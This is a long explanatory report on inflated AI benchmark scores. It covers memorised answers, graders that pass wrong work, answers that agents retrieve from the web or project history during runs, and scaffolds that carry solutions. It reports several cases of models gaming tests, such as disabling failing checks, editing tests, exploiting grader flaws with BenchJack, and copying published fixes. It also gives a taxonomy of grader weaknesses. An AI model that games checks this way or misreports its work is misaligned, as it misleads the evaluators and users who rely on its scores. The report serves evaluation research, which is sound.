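An evaluator can check for memorised answers on a test that requires searching the web by removing the search tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and still scored 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. Some of its longer replies contained deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it scored on short replies a better upper limit for memorised answers.

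### How much memory adds to a score

Anthropic has also rescored three versions of SWE-bench without the tasks that its models may have memorised. A judging model compares each patch with the reference solution and estimates the probability of memorisation. It checks for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other solutions would have worked, and is instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looks for copied comments. If any attempt by any model looks suspicious, Anthropic removes the task for all of them.

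At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each version and reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on Verified, 9.5 on Multilingual and 24.4 on Pro, so most of each lead remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

The 3.5 points are only the change in the lead, and the score itself could be inflated by more. When Anthropic put the suspect tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder suspect tasks. Suppose a model passes 94% of the tasks whether or not the suspect ones are included. If the suspect tasks are 12% of the test and the model would have passed only 60% of them without memorisation, it would have scored about 90% on the full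 test. Memorisation added about 4 points, but removing the suspect tasks leaves the score at 94%.

Screens for copied code also miss a model that remembers only a parameter's name and writes the rest itself. They can flag honest work too, because a correct patch is more likely than a wrong one to resemble the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a similar comparison for its own programming test. The passing solutions were far from being copies, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the test is free of contamination.

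Other estimates are larger. *BenchChecker* reports that removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the scores of the top ten entries by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. Every entry lost more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter ones. If memory helps most with hard tasks, it will particularly affect comparisons between the best models, which already pass most of the easy tasks. Endor Labs, a security company, confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of the 200 tasks in its secure programming test. Nearly all of the cheating came from recalling published fixes, which the company says no prompt instruction can prevent.

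Developers don't always remove suspect tasks from the scores they advertise. *SWE Atlas* states that Anthropic removed them for Claude Opus 4.7. But in the announcement footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic says only that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without them. The blog post objects that Anthropic published 64.3% without a rescored figure. Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 80% for Claude Fable 5. For the memorisation screen, it refers readers to the April card, which tested earlier models. The 80.3% still includes any tasks that Mythos 5 passed from memory.

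## Graders that pass wrong answers

A model that hasn't memorised any answers will still score too high if the grader passes wrong ones. Checking that the reference solution passes shows that the grader accepts one right answer, but not that it rejects wrong ones.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used agent tests and found seven in which a pass didn't reliably mean the agent had done the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets out what test makers should check for each kind of grader.

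### How each kind of grader fails

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with stored text. If the whole answer has to match, the usual mistake is to fail a right answer that is worded differently. If the stored text only has to appear somewhere in the reply, wrong answers can also pass. For example, if the right answer is "Canberra", a reply that lists every possible answer would pass, and so would "It isn't Canberra". τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, graded a few of its tasks this way, and an agent that returned the entire database would have passed them.

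The projects' own developers wrote SWE-bench's unit tests to check one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of gap in these tests. Some of the relevant code never runs, and some runs only on inputs for which wrong and right versions give the same result. In one Django task, the fix has to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but the original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

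*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another Django example, in which a complete fix must change both how the framework escapes special characters and how it later processes web addresses. The tests check only the escaping, so a partial fix passes. Having many tests doesn't help if they are all alike. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics chips, tested each program on random inputs but varied only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

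Other graders check the state of a system after the agent finishes, such as the contents of a booking database. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, like changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy check on any harness, and any score above zero needs an explanation.

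State checks can also rely on the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader looked for a trace in a log without confirming that the attack had worked, which inflated scores by 32.5%. *Veritas* (2026) found that the checks for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, accepted a corrupted output.

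A model used as a grader can miss faults that a person would notice. WebArena, a test of web browsing, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and its judging model accepted an empty reply to them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in agents that handle transactions. A judge that weak may report no faults even when there are many.

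Graders also fail right answers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a programming test. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and only 2 let wrong work pass. In all but one case, the test's makers had first blamed the model. A faulty grader's scores can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how often it makes each kind of mistake.

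### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

Let f be the share of wrong work that the grader passes and m the share of right work that it fails. If the true share of right work is t, then right work contributes t(1 − m) to the observed pass rate, and wrong work contributes (1 − t)f:

**observed = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f**

Solving for t gives the correction:

**t = (observed − f) / (1 − f − m)**

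Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test misses some patients and flags some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models used as judges and estimates their error rates from a sample of answers whose correctness is already known.

Suppose a model passes 70% of its tasks and the grader fails 5% of right work. The corrected score then depends on f:

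| Share of wrong work passed (f) | Corrected score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 4% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 10% |
| 40% | 54.5% | 26% |

If the grader passes 20% of wrong attempts (f = 20%), for example, then about 667 of every 1,000 attempts are right and 333 are wrong. The grader passes 633 of the right attempts and 67 of the wrong ones, for a total of 700. If f is below about 12%, the correction raises the score, because the grader wrongly fails more attempts than it wrongly passes.

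The last column is easy to confuse with f. Audits often report the share of passes that are wrong, which is much smaller than f when a model does most tasks correctly. Using that figure in place of f in the formula would correct the score by too little.

The formula also gives a ceiling of 1 − m, the score a perfect model would get. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, the company that makes a rival programming test, DeepSWE. Datacurve had a judging model assess attempts at 30 random tasks, and concluded that the grader accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. With those error rates, a perfect model would score 76%, close to the ceiling of about 75% estimated from OpenAI's audit. An observed score of 60% would also rise to 76% after correction.

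Correcting the 80.3% reported for SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's estimated error rates would give 106%, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) write in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the error rates don't fit the score. Datacurve's estimates may be off, because they come from a small sample of 30 tasks. The rates may also be about right for most models but not for this one, because the grader will reject fewer correct solutions from a model that has memorised the original fixes.

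Even when the error rates fit, they are usually uncertain. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

The same happens with capability scores. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks, observes a pass rate of 70%, and estimates f at 40% and m at 5% by having people check 50 wrong attempts and 50 right ones. The standard error is about 2 points for the observed score and about 7.5 points for the corrected score of 54.5%. Checking more attempts reduces the corrected score's standard error. But as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, it doesn't help if the grader's error rates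 differ between the checked attempts and the test itself.

### How much wrong work passes on SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues measured this by writing stricter tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for code the original tests didn't reach, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and further tests to catch any that passed. The researchers ran the stricter tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 leaderboard entries. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The entries lost an average of 14.6 points, and the leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping to fifth place.

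Stricter tests can also be wrong, especially if they are based on the reference solution. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to that solution, so they rewrote or removed those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches and an average loss of 11.2 points. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the number of affected tasks doesn't show how many correct patches the new tests reject. The researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so at least in that sample, most of the rejected patches seem to have been wrong.

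Other estimates are lower. UTBoost, an earlier set of additional tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. A low figure may only mean that the audit's checks were weak, so these figures are better treated as minimum estimates.

Human reviewers are stricter still. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches alongside the original human ones, without telling them which were which. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that the share of AI patches they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style or for ignoring the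 project's conventions, so this gap doesn't measure how many patches were wrong.

METR's reviewers also looked at patches the grader had failed, from 27 tasks, and found valid work in only one. That is fewer than one would expect from OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found overly strict tests in many of the harder tasks. The reviewers covered only three of the twelve projects, so m is also uncertain.

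*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for weak tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 50 tasks and running them against the official tests. One task was excluded because its reference solution didn't work. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of the remaining 49 tasks (29%). This happened in the first round for nine of the 14, and for the other five only after the model had seen why its earlier patches failed.

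Rajan then compared 134 public submissions' scores on the 14 weak tasks and the 35 others. The submissions scored 25.64 points higher on the weak tasks, partly because those tasks were easier. When Rajan compared tasks that human developers had put in the same difficulty group, the gap fell to 14.14 points, with a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48.

That interval is too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as independent measurements. They all cover the same 14 weak tasks and the same 35 others. If the 14 are easier for a reason that the difficulty ratings miss, nearly every submission will do better on them, so the fact that 123 of the 134 did adds little extra evidence.

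If we assume that average pass rates for tasks of similar difficulty have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between a random group of 14 tasks and a random group of 35 would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 33. The tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

Rajan didn't check whether the submissions' patches for the weak tasks were wrong, so some of the 14 points may come from correct patches on easier tasks. Even if all 14 points were inflation, they would apply to only 29% of tasks and add about 4 points to the total score. Yu and colleagues tested the patches, so their results are better evidence of the size of the problem.

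Repairing a grader can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write new tests for 11 of the weakest tasks, and a judging model approved the tests for 10 of them. When Rajan ran each new test on its task's reference solution, the reference solution failed 65 of the 105. Without that check, the repaired graders would have rejected correct work.

### Why one error rate doesn't fit every model

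The correction needs a value for f, but f depends on both the grader and the wrong answers it receives. A test that tries only text passwords will catch a patch that crashes on every password but miss one that crashes only on numbers. If one model tends to make the first mistake and another the second, the test will have a low f for the first model and a high f for the second.

Yu and colleagues' figures show that f differs between the top two entries on the leaderboard. If the stricter tests are always right and the original ones never failed correct work, the leader got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. The original tests passed its wrong answers on 16.6% of all tasks, so its f was 44%. The second entry's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4% under the stricter tests, which gives an f of 35%. Using 35% for both would correct the leader's score to 67.5% and keep it in first place. Using the leader's own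 f corrects its score to 62.2%, behind the second entry.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a worse case with judging models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judging models scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting Gemma's and Qwen's scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

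The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one judge, 1 − f − m was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by that quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any error in f or m. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for that judge then ran from about −64 to +53 points. Another method, which relies mainly on human-checked answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

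The problem is more serious when a model exploits the grader's weak spots, because its wrong answers are then more likely to pass. Suppose two models each do half the tasks correctly and the grader rejects 5% of correct answers. If the grader passes 20% of the first model's wrong answers (f = 20%), the observed score is 57.5%, which the formula correctly converts to 50%. The second model exploits what the grader overlooks, so its f is 60% and its observed score is 77.5%. An evaluator who still uses an f of 20% will convert that score to 76.7% and report a false improvement of nearly 27 points.

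This could easily happen, because developers train programming models by rewarding them when tests pass. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have seen models make tests pass during training without doing the requested work. An f measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

Elicitation can raise f too. An evaluator who allows several attempts and counts the best one gives the model more chances to succeed, but also gives the grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. If each wrong attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of three wrong attempts will pass 49% of the time. The real increase is usually smaller because weak tests are concentrated in certain tasks.

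### What a model could exploit, and what models have exploited

A grader can do well on ordinary attempts and still have many gaps. Datacurve's audit found that DeepSWE's grader passed wrong work only 0.3% of the time. *Veritas* found that on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the grader gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. Some of those pieces may not have mattered much, but even if they all did, the two results are compatible, because the audit's rate reflects only the work models happened to submit, not everything the grader would accept.

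Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for such gaps systematically. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code and get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It had to use the official harness and rely only on information and actions that a model would have during a normal run. The researchers sort the flaws into eight classes:

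| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Open to instructions | Text in the submission can influence a judging model |
| Weak string matching | Superficial features of an answer are enough to pass |
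| Gaps in the grading logic | The checks cover something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. One flaw in how the harness separates the agent from the grader may therefore matter more than a long list of other flaws. Zhu and colleagues had found such a flaw in SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100% by altering the tests that graded it.

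Fixing the flaws worked well only where the basic design was sound. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought those four below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, to zero. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, patches were easy to get around.

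BenchJack shows that graders can pass an agent that hasn't done the tasks, but not how often this happens. Its agent was told to avoid doing the tasks and could read the whole benchmark beforehand, while a model under test is normally just given a task.

CAISI searched transcripts from its own ordinary evaluations and found that five models (Claude Opus 4, o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o) had passed some tasks on its 15-task version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the intended security flaw. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to make a server stop responding, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, and each task is worth almost 7 percentage points.

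On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with patches that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem, for example by disabling a failing check. CAISI found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Unsuccessful attempts to get around the tests were much more common. For example, some models edited the test files, but the harness restores those files before grading. CAISI says its search may have missed cases, and these models are all more than a year old.

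Five tasks out of 498 is only 1%, while Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected a fifth of passing patches. The two figures cover different models and different faults. CAISI was looking for patches that clearly evaded the task, while many of the patches Yu and colleagues rejected look like honest but incomplete work. A search for cheating won't find those, so a low cheating rate doesn't mean the grader is reliable.

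If the model did 64% of the tasks correctly in C's run, a faulty grader would have to pass half of the other 36% to produce C's score of 82. A fault that large in the official tests would be a shared error, so the more likely cause is something C changed, such as the judging model or a scaffold that gave the model more chances to exploit the same weak tests. A and B can check by running C's saved submissions through their own grader. If the score drops to the low sixties, C's grader is at fault. If it stays near 82, stricter tests or human reviewers can show whether the submissions are correct.

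## Answers reached during the run

Even a perfect grader passes a fix the model copied, because the fix is correct. Unlike memorisation, copying during the run depends on what each evaluator lets the model open, search or download, so it is more likely to raise only one evaluator's score.

### Where models find the answers

Sometimes the answer is already in the task's files. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. CAISI discovered that a configuration file accidentally included one of the flags and that agents had found it there.

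An environment can also leak a clue rather than the whole answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine but couldn't, because that copy already included the fix. It inferred that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

In tests based on real software projects, the project's later history is a common source of leaked answers. The test makers return the code to its state just before a fix, but the project folder normally includes a record of every change. That record contains the fix unless someone deletes the later entries.

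The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a series of programming models, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used outdated images (saved copies of the task environments) that gave the model access to later changes to the code. They reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. The IQuest Coder Team's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that keep benchmark items out of the training data, but these filters don't stop a model from finding answers in the test environment.

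SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their images, so the error now affects only evaluators who haven't updated. Cursor's study, described below, used some of the old copies.

The web is a larger source of answers. A project's public page usually shows the finished fix, and people who competed in old hacking challenges often publish write-ups of them. One agent in Cursor's study found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Package managers, the tools that install software libraries, can also supply answers and are easier to overlook. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had installed the latest version of a library it was supposed to fix and read the corrected code.

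Evaluators differ in which ways of looking up answers they block. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all repository history later than the bug report, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In the runs whose transcripts CAISI later searched, it allowed internet access so that agents could install the software their tasks required. A model that looks up fixes could therefore score higher with CAISI than with Epoch AI, even if both used the same tasks, scaffold and grader.

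Closing the network can also make some tasks unusable. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and one typical reason is that a task's tests need network access.

### Cursor's study of SWE-Bench Pro

The largest measured effect comes from Cursor, which used a language model to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro. The audit checked whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked one out. The auditing model was given the task description and the full attempt, but not whether the attempt had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgement.

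It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. (These two figures include failed attempts, so they needn't add up to 63%.)

Jain doesn't give an error rate for the auditing model, so the 63% is hard to assess on its own. Cursor also did a sealed rerun, with the known routes to the answer closed, which doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. The harness replaced the project's history with a single entry before each attempt and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access, except to an approved list of sites for installing software.

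Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8's drop of 14.1 points on 731 tasks is far too large to be luck, but it is much smaller than you might expect from the 63%, because the model could solve many of the tasks without the published fix.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, with more models and effort settings. Some of the results were:

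| Model and effort setting | Routes open | Routes closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points when the model could access the web and the project's history, but only 2.8 when it couldn't. About two-thirds of the apparent gain from better elicitation therefore depended on that access. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 also shrank without access, from 6.4 points to 1.6, which is small enough to be due to chance.

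Some of the drop may reflect real ability rather than leakage, because closing the network also takes away documentation that a programmer could legitimately read. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that ordinary documentation doesn't help much on these tests, although a newer model might make better use of it.

The 73.0% may also still reflect some leakage. The sealed harness let agents reach the sites that distribute software libraries, which normally carry newer versions that include the fixes. Unless Cursor also blocked those versions, a model could have gotten the fixes the same way o3 did in CAISI's transcripts. Jain describes the network control as only a best effort.

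The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Cursor saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when it told the model to keep working without stopping. An evaluator might well add that instruction to improve elicitation, and would then get a more inflated score.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It develops a model that competes with others it tested, and it has a private benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain recommends as an example of a test less open to this problem. Doubts about public benchmarks could make CursorBench more attractive. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, at 20.7 points, and Jain says Cursor doesn't treat that model's original score as reliable. A company trying only to embarrass its competitors would probably have left that result out.

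Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.8 are closer to Cursor's sealed scores than to its open ones. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which copies Anthropic's results from the model's system card, gives 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 84.4% on SWE-bench Multilingual. On SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor's open score was about 18 points higher than Anthropic's, and its sealed score was 3.8 points higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's open score was about 7 points higher, and its sealed score was 2.4 points lower.

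Anyone who used the highest SWE-Bench Pro score as the reference would have concluded that Anthropic had failed to bring out 18 points of its own model's ability. Scaffolds and prompts may explain part of that gap, but 14 of the points disappeared in Cursor's rerun when Cursor changed only access.

### Why copying doesn't always raise the score

Other audits found more copying by Opus 4.6 than its tiny drop suggests. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve judged Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to have passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from project histories 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The talk's figures include failed attempts.

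Datacurve and Cursor may have used different prompts and scaffolds. Both results can also be right, because copying raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. If Opus 4.6 mostly copied fixes it could have written itself, blocking access to the history would change how it worked but barely affect its score.

Anthropic found the same problem on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online. The test requires searching the web, so evaluators can't cut off access to it. Anthropic instead blocks pages known to contain the answers and checks transcripts for leaks that the blocking missed. In March 2026, after improving those checks, it corrected the scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

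When several copies of the model worked together on the test, the improved checks flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-copy result, the checks flagged three more questions. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, and that score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

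Each correction reduced the number of correct answers by three, although the first involved almost four times as many leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 leaked answers wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Either way, leakage changed the score very little.

### When leakage is small

CAISI found little leakage in its own transcripts, even though its agents had internet access. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked at newer code before passing 2 of the 498 tasks (0.4%). GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had no such passes. Opus 4 looked at later changes in some projects' histories, but never at the fix it was supposed to write.

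On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that such cases make up at least 0.3% of all Cybench transcripts. The effect on GPT-5's score could be larger than 0.3%, since each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. With one attempt per task, three such passes could raise the score by up to 7.5 points. The effect would be smaller if CAISI ran each task several times.

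Access to a leaked answer can also matter less than a quick reading of the results suggests. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) studied three search agents from Perplexity on three tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They looked for questions where the agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets. In one transcript, the agent abandoned its own calculation and gave the answer it had found.

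About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were affected. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Comparing accuracy on the affected questions with accuracy on the rest wouldn't have isolated the effect, because the affected questions might be easier.

CAISI's *Background* describes this figure as a drop of about 15% in the models' performance, without mentioning that it covers only the affected questions. If the drop is 15 percentage points on 3.4% of a test, the total score falls by about half a point.

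But blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, were consistently lower than with unrestricted search. Newer pages had evidently helped. Some may have repeated the test questions, but others may have been legitimate sources, so not all of the drop can be counted as leakage. The date filter could also let through pages with missing dates.

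The effect also depended on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using their own companies' search tools, almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. So two evaluators who both allow web access could get different amounts of leakage.

These small effects don't show that open access is safe with newer models. The tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro have published fixes, so the availability of answers doesn't explain why CAISI found so much less copying than Cursor. The prompts and CAISI's older models are more likely reasons.

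Another software company, Superconductor, saw the same change within its own tests. *Preventing agent cheating* reports that looking up the solution was uncommon among the agents the company first tested, but that it found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 attempts by Grok 4.5. Thirty attempts from one vendor are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an evaluator can't assume a new model will behave like the last one.

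### When the scaffold supplies the answer

In all these cases, the model found the answer itself. A scaffold can also supply the answer, which can raise the score of even a model that never looks for it. This error nearly always affects only results from that scaffold.

Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, ranks scaffolds and models that outside developers submit. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* describes three submissions with this kind of problem, including OB-1 and Pilot. OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored inside its program. The Terminal-Bench team removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests during set-up. QuantFlow said this was accidental and left over from adapting its internal software. The team removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

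The third agent, ForgeCode, started each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several attempts, it found the solution online and put it in that file. The team changed the scores for those attempts to zero but kept the submission.

The penalties differ because the Terminal-Bench team distinguishes what the submitter does from what the model does. The team defines cheating as a submitter altering the test to gain an advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. If the model finds a solution online by itself, the team calls that reward hacking and fails only the attempt. This is a sensible way to decide on penalties, but an answer that reaches the model by accident inflates the score as much as one supplied on purpose.

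Scaffold leakage complicates the comparison between A, B and C. If A runs C's scaffold in a sealed harness and its score rises to 82, C may have elicited the model better, or the scaffold may contain solutions, in which case A has brought them into the harness and reproduced C's error. A therefore has to check the scaffold's files and prompts for task-specific material before running it. Encrypted solutions like OB-1's are hard to find by reading, so a better check is to try the scaffold on new tasks of similar difficulty. Stored answers won't help there, but a scaffold that elicits the model better should keep most of its advantage.

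Hints are harder to judge than complete answers. A prompt that tells the model to run the project's tests before submitting is ordinary elicitation, because it would help with almost any bug. A prompt that names the file to change in a particular task gives away part of the answer. Instructions that a developer has repeatedly adjusted while watching results on the same test fall between the two. New tasks also help here, because advice that works only on the original tasks won't raise the score on new ones.

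### Whether a found answer should count

Kirgis and colleagues classify looking up a benchmark's answers as a cause of overestimated ability, though they discuss the general objection that outcomes are what ultimately matter. Some people would count a retrieved answer as a success because programmers often look things up, and someone who needs a bug fixed may not care whether the fix is original. Finding the right change in a large project and applying it correctly also takes skill.

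The main reason to disagree is that people use capability scores to predict how a model will do on other work. A company that wants to know whether a model can fix its private software learns little from a test in which the model downloaded the fixes, because nobody has published fixes for that software. The same is true of a government that wants to know whether a model can break into systems with no published walkthrough.

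Some real bugs have published fixes, and a model that finds them is useful, so it matters how often such fixes exist. Suppose one in ten of a company's bugs has a published fix, and access to it helps Opus 4.8 as much as open access did in Cursor's study. The expected pass rate would be the sealed score of 73.0% plus a tenth of 14.1 points, or about 74.4%. That is much closer to the sealed score than to the open score of 87.1%, which comes from a test where every task has a published fix.

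Some tests should keep web access. BrowseComp would be pointless without it, and a hacking test meant to represent a real attacker should probably allow access to manuals and general advice. CAISI uses a more practical criterion than whether the agent had web access. It counts a solution as contaminated if the agent used information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting the test represents. Under this criterion, an agent can use a manual for the target software but not a walkthrough of the same challenge.

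CAISI's criterion covers unintended solutions even when the prompt doesn't forbid them, because they make the measurement wrong regardless of the model's motives or whether it could have known they were unintended. A model that looks up a fix when nobody has told it not to may be doing exactly what a user would want, but its score doesn't show how well it can write a fix itself.

The access rules therefore have to be part of the score's definition. The same model scored 87.1% on the same tasks with the web and project history available, and 73.0% with both closed. These scores measure different abilities, and neither is a better-elicited version of the other. Hamin and Edelman recommend agreeing on the permitted tools and restrictions for each benchmark, which would make evaluators' results easier to compare.

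They also recommend stating the rules in the prompt, but a written rule is a weak substitute for blocking access to the answers. If the model can still use the web and the prompt only forbids looking up the fix, the score depends partly on whether the model obeys, and of two equally able models, the one that obeys will score lower.

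## Mistakes in the evaluator's own procedure

A score can be too high because the evaluator's code has a bug or the evaluator counted the attempts wrongly, even if the model did nothing unusual and the test is sound. Such mistakes are mostly local errors, and some are as large as C's 18 points. They are usually easier to find than memorised answers, because many show up in a run whose correct result the evaluator already knows.

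### Bugs in the scoring code

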